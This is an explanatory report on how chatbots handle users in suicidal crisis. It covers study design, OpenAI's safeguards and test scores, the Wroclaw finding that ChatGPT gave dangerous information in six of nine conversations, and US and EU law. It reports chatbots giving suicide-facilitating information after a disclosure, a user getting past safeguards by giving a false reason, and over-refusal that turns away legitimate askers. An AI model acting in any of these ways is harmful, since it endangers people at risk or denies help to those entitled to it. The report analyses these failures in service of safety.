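Nobody has yet measured well how people in a suicidal crisis fare if they use a chatbot, compared with similar people who don't. The hard part is finding similar people. Suppose 10% of people in a severe crisis and 2% of those in a milder one attempt suicide within a year. If 60% of chatbot users are in the severe group but only 30% of non-users are, then 6.8% of users and 4.4% of non-users will attempt suicide even if the chatbot has no effect. If the chatbot prevented a quarter of its users' attempts, their rate would fall to 5.1%, which is still higher than the non-users' rate, so the chatbot would look harmful. The comparison could also make a chatbot look better than it is, since people who are willing to describe their thoughts to a chatbot may be more willing to accept help from anyone.

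A randomised trial would remove this bias, but it would have to be large. An estimated three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide within a couple of years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one fifth in that rate, researchers would need nearly 10,000 people in each group. Attempts are more common than deaths, so a trial that counted attempts could be smaller. Researchers would also struggle to keep the comparison group away from chatbots that anyone can use for free, and it would be unethical to give someone in crisis a product they believed to be dangerous.

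Companies could more easily compare two versions of a safeguard. When OpenAI introduces a change that it expects to help, it could first give the change to a random half of its users and see whether more of them contact a crisis line or a trusted person than users in the other half. This would show whether the safeguard changes what people do, but not whether using a chatbot is better than using none, because both groups would have one.

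Researchers could address the larger question by following people over time. Shah and Morrin call for long-term studies of whole populations, because they could not tell from their own case how common such harm is. They considered the chatbot one of several influences on that patient's psychosis, not the main cause. Such studies would have to record how ill people were before they started using a chatbot, to avoid the bias described above.

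An average result might hide harm to some users. A chatbot that prevented 30 suicide attempts and led to ten others would look beneficial overall, but those ten people might have had something in common that a better safeguard could detect, such as repeatedly asking for information after disclosing a plan. Finding that pattern would require the conversations and medical outcomes of the same people, with their consent. Companies currently hold most of the conversations, and health services hold most of the outcomes.

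## What makers and lawmakers require of chatbots in a crisis

OpenAI and several American states set their requirements before anyone had done such studies. They assumed that a person in crisis is safer if the chatbot recognises the danger and points to someone who can help. On the sixth day of the Wroclaw study, ChatGPT pointed to help in all nine conversations but still gave dangerous information in six of them.

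### OpenAI's safeguards for users in crisis

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide or self-harm instructions and to show local crisis resources instead. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router, a program that sent the parts of a conversation showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. For users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, OpenAI later sent these parts to GPT-5 Instant instead, which could respond faster.

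This kind of routing doesn't bring another person into the conversation. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected users at risk of suicide or self-harm directly to human support or reported them to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might report imminent threats against other people, but not self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

OpenAI can alert people the user knows. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive a notification if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a similar option for adults in May. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small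 trained team then reviews the case. If the reviewers agree that it may be serious, the contact gets a short message, without chat details, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour. That could be fast enough for a friend to reach the user and help. But ChatGPT answers a dangerous question in seconds, so an alert can help the user after a failure like those found in the Wroclaw study but can't prevent it.

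The short safety notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next are more relevant to prevention. OpenAI says a specially trained model writes the notes, which are kept for a limited time and used only for serious safety concerns. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a warning sign or miss a real one.

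### OpenAI's published self-harm scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on the models it introduced to ChatGPT on 6 August, reports three kinds of self-harm score, each measuring the share of replies that complied with the company's safety policies. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases and ran the adult tests without the filters used in the real product.

| Model | Difficult prompts | Simulated long conversations | Users under 18 |
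|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 84.4% | 83.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 87.5% | 85.2% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 93.4% | 90.1% | 98.7% |

The higher scores for under-18s do not show that ChatGPT is safer with teenagers, because those tests use different cases and standards.

The long-conversation test is the closest to the Wroclaw study. A program plays a difficult user who adapts to the model's replies, and every reply counts toward the result. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policies in 9.9% of its replies, significantly more than the 3.3% for the model it replaced. If violations occurred independently, a conversation with ten replies would have about a 65% chance of containing at least one, compared with 29% for the older model.

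The 65% is close to ChatGPT's six in nine in Wroclaw only because the example assumes ten replies. Violations also tend to cluster in certain conversations, and OpenAI's policies cover more than facilitating information. The calculation still shows that a model can score 90% per reply and fail in most difficult conversations.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and said that online experiments had found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. This is reassuring about ordinary use but weaker evidence about users who press for information after disclosing a plan. Such users are rare, so a trial could include too few of them to detect a change.

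OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent but the conversation as a whole can. These tests are a more direct check on the weakness the Wroclaw team exposed than a set of explicit questions would be. Astra made significant gains on them, both with and without safety information from earlier chats, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. Users of the cheaper GPT-6 Sol may not see the same improvement, because that model performed only about as well as its GPT-5.6 counterpart on the standard set of difficult prompts. OpenAI released another generation, GPT-6.2, in November, so the August scores no longer cover its newest models.

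### DeepSeek, Replika and two larger competitors

DeepSeek had no public policy on suicidal users when Saltz and Leibowicz checked in February 2026. Its terms of use referred to each country's age-restriction laws, and a December 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found no public safety framework. The company may have safeguards it hasn't described, but without a published policy, outsiders can't tell whether the seven failures in Wroclaw broke DeepSeek's own rules.

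Replika's terms of service have described the product as software for improving mood and emotional wellbeing, and its maker as not being a healthcare or medical device provider. Users can learn from this that they shouldn't rely on Replika for treatment, but not what the chatbot will do if they become suicidal while using it.

According to Saltz and Leibowicz, if Google's filters classify a message as very probably about suicide or self-harm, Gemini shows crisis resources and doesn't continue the conversation. Claude and ChatGPT do continue it. Anthropic shows a crisis banner, runs automated tests of whether Claude agrees with a user's hopeless thoughts, and works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. ChatGPT may offer grounding exercises, which direct a distressed person's attention to their surroundings.

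Gemini's approach leaves fewer opportunities for a dangerous reply if the filter recognises the danger, but the user then has nobody to talk to unless they call the number.

### The Wroclaw team's minimum standards

After the 2025 test of 29 chatbots, Kotas listed what a chatbot should have before anyone offers it as a crisis tool. Wroclaw Medical University quotes him as calling for correct local emergency numbers, automatic escalation when the system detects risk, and a clear statement that the chatbot does not replace human contact. He also wanted privacy protection to stop companies from trading in what users disclose. The table compares each standard with the 2026 result.

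| Standard | Would it have prevented the sixth-day failures? |
|---|---|
| Correct local emergency numbers | No. ChatGPT gave crisis contacts in all nine conversations, including the six unsafe ones |
| Automatic escalation | Only if it also stopped the chatbot from giving the information |
| Statement that the chatbot does not replace human contact | No. It leaves the rest of the reply unchanged |
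| Privacy protection | No. Strict limits on memory could even make the failures harder to prevent |

Escalation could help the most, but it can mean a banner, a stricter model, an alert to a friend or a transfer to a counsellor. A banner would have added little to the crisis contacts ChatGPT was already giving. A transfer early in the week might have brought in a counsellor before the user asked anything dangerous.

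These measures also depend on the chatbot detecting a crisis. *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026) describes a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal ideation, so even a perfect escalation procedure would have done nothing in the other ten.

Privacy conflicts with suicide prevention if the user starts a new chat each day, because the chatbot needs some record of the earlier chats, which is among the most sensitive information a company can hold. A brief note that expires and that the company can't use for advertising would be a reasonable compromise, but the company would still have to store the user's disclosure.

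None of the four standards requires a chatbot to withhold information that could make a suicide attempt easier. The omission is understandable, since the 2025 test apparently didn't include requests for such information. The 2026 result shows why a fifth standard is needed. Once a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot should not give such information, however the user frames the question. The team also wants independent audits, which could test this fifth standard by repeating the sixth-day check.

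### State laws in the United States

According to Moen, two state laws require a crisis protocol, a set procedure for responding to signs of suicide risk. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operators of chatbots that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time | Operators of AI companions designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining personal dialogue |
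| What the protocol must do | Prevent content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, including by referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm, including by referring the user to crisis services |
| Penalty | Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

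Replika easily fits both definitions, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek are harder to classify. California exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People use ChatGPT for far more than that, and its memory can help sustain something like a relationship, so there is a good argument that California's law covers it. New York's definition is narrower because it requires all three features, and a general-purpose chatbot may seldom ask personal questions unprompted.

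Both laws also require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, while California requires reminders that often only if the operator knows the user is a minor. These disclosures only partly meet Kotas's demand for a clear statement, because telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't tell them that it can't replace human help.

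Illinois, as Judd and colleagues mention, bars AI from providing mental health services. Under its 2025 law, the state can fine anyone who offers therapy through AI without a licensed professional up to $10,000 per violation. The law doesn't require general-purpose chatbots to have a crisis protocol. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots limits companies' ability to sell or share what users tell them, which is closer to the Wroclaw team's privacy standard. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation.

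Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's law requires operators to detect suicidal ideation, refer users to crisis services, and take reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. The attorney general and injured users can enforce it under the state's consumer protection act. Oregon's law lets injured users sue for $1,000 per violation.

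### Does a duty to refer include a duty to withhold?

Requiring a company to refer users to a crisis line does not by itself require it to withhold dangerous information. If New York's law covers ChatGPT, the nine sixth-day conversations would seem to meet its explicit requirements, because ChatGPT apparently detected the risk and gave crisis contacts each time. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that giving a user information that makes suicide easier does not "address" suicidal ideation, but the law doesn't state this explicitly.

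California's law goes further by requiring a protocol for preventing suicide-related content. The crisis referral is only one part of that protocol, which should also prevent output like ChatGPT's six unsafe conversations.

Read literally, California's term "suicide content" could include a chatbot asking whether the user is thinking about suicide, which clinicians recommend. A cautious company might therefore end every conversation about suicide. Washington's wording is more precise because it focuses on encouragement and descriptions of how to self-harm, but it may still miss some facts that make an attempt easier without describing how to carry one out.

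California also requires the operator to maintain a protocol but doesn't set a success rate for it. Six failures in nine would be evidence that a protocol is weak, but a company could answer that it had one and that the researchers deliberately got around it. The researchers couldn't sue over their simulated conversations, because the law lets only injured people sue. The lawsuits already under way rely mostly on older rules about negligence and defective products, which don't depend on whether a chatbot counts as a companion.

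From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they issued. ChatGPT's sixth-day conversations would add nine referrals to that count, from safe and unsafe conversations alike. A rising count could mean better detection, more users in crisis or more false alarms. The state would learn more if it also required companies to report how often independent testers obtained information that could facilitate suicide after clearly disclosing risk.

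### What EU law requires in Poland

EU law has no equivalent of the crisis protocols that New York and California require. A company offering a chatbot in Poland must instead comply with several broader laws, none written mainly to protect suicidal users.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Large companies that break this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that distort a person's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine for breaking this ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A companion chatbot that used guilt to isolate a disabled user from other people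 might fall under the ban. A factual answer to a hypothetical question is a poor fit for it, because the chatbot hasn't necessarily manipulated or deceived anyone.

The General Data Protection Regulation specially protects health data, which can include a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process such data, and serious violations can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority used the law to fine Replika's maker, Luka, one of the three companies in the Wroclaw study, €5 million. The reasons included the lack of a proper legal basis and adequate age checks. The law therefore supports the Wroclaw team's privacy standard, but it doesn't specify which questions a chatbot should refuse.

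A chatbot counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. Regulators look for that intention in the label, instructions and advertising. An app sold as a treatment for depression is probably a medical device, even if it runs on the same model as ChatGPT. The fact that millions of people discuss depression with ChatGPT doesn't make it a medical device. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't necessarily protect a company that advertises its chatbot as a treatment.

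Medical software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent body before it goes on sale. If a wrong decision could cause death, the software can fall into the highest risk class. Patryk Piotrowski of the Wroclaw team has suggested that chatbots could one day screen for risk and send therapists summaries and warnings between sessions. A product sold for that purpose would very likely be a medical device and face much stricter checks than ChatGPT does now. It would probably also count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

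The more openly a company says that its chatbot helps people in crisis, the more safety evidence it has to produce, while a general-purpose chatbot can have the same conversations with far less scrutiny. An EU directive on defective products could narrow this gap. It covers software, and member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective chatbot causes death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm, the person harmed or their family could bring a claim without proving that the maker was careless. They would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although courts can ease that burden in technically complex cases.

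### Who loses when a chatbot refuses more often

Some people whose questions come near facilitating information are trying to prevent a suicide, so the simple safeguard of refusing all such questions would turn them away. A mother who has just learned that her son is suicidal may need to know what to lock away, and a refusal makes it harder for her to keep him safe. Researchers, nurses and teachers also have good reasons to ask.

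A chatbot can't verify the reasons users give for their questions. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who describes getting past a chatbot's safeguards during a period of suicidal thoughts by giving a false reason. People in his position could also use any exception made for those who claim to be researchers.

A better rule would depend mainly on what the user has disclosed. ChatGPT could help the worried mother with general safety advice and refuse the same details to someone who has spent days describing a wish to die. The rule would sometimes wrongly refuse someone, such as a researcher who had discussed their own depression the week before. But the researcher can easily look elsewhere, whereas the wrong answer to a person in crisis could contribute to a death. OpenAI says it is training ChatGPT to use context in roughly this way.

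A chatbot can refuse to give dangerous information without ending the conversation. Judd and colleagues studied how a model can withdraw without refusing outright. Forty-three US therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each message introduced one risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and the order varied between clients. The participants then checked all 829 replies against five clinical criteria.

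Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, but only 14% invited them to keep talking. These invitations became rarer as risk factors accumulated, even though the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk over the same conversations. When the client disclosed past self-injury in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance when the same disclosure came first.

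The therapists were acting, so the study can't show whether someone in crisis would feel rejected, as Judd and colleagues fear. It covers only one model, and invitations after a disclosure of self-injury were rare even at the start. Its results are still a reason not to judge a safeguard only by what it blocks. A reply could meet all five of the study's criteria while withholding every dangerous fact, so a developer doesn't have to choose between giving users dangerous information and abandoning them.

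Ending the conversation is riskiest for users who are not willing to tell anyone else. Saltz and Leibowicz report estimates that more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, because of cost, waiting lists, stigma or fear of the consequences. Some fear that a helpline will send the police. That fear can be well founded, especially among minority groups at higher risk of police violence.

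### Alerts that help and alerts that silence

Alerts to friends and parents can bring in someone who knows the person and can visit them, which a hotline number can't do. But they carry a similar risk, because users can learn from them not to mention suicide.

Whether alerts help overall depends on how many users they lead to talk to another person and how many they deter from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Suppose that 10% of users who disclose such thoughts to a chatbot currently go on to talk to another person, and that alerts would raise this to 30% of those who still disclose. Even if alerts stopped half of the original group from disclosing, 15% of that group would still reach someone. But if alerts raised the rate only to 12%, fewer people would reach someone than without alerts if more than one user in six stopped disclosing. This calculation assumes that all users are at equal risk,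 although those who stop disclosing may be the ones in most danger.

OpenAI's adult feature reduces this risk because users choose whether to enrol and whom to name. The alerts also leave out transcripts, which should help. But people without a trusted friend can't benefit, and isolation is a risk factor for suicide. Some people will also enrol when well and regret it in a crisis. They can remove the contact at any time, which respects their wishes but lets them switch off the protection when they most need it.

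Teenagers have less control. A parent may be the best person to help, or part of the reason the teenager is in distress. Saltz and Leibowicz leave open how to balance a teenager's privacy against a parent's rights, and whether a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old should have the same protections. They also note that many under-age users can get around age checks by lying. A teenager who expects an alert can lie about their age or switch to a chatbot that doesn't send alerts.

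OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many alerts it sends, how often the contact gets in touch, and whether people who enrol become less willing to mention suicidal thoughts. The last would be the hardest to measure, because a user who stops confiding in ChatGPT may look the same in the data as one who has recovered.
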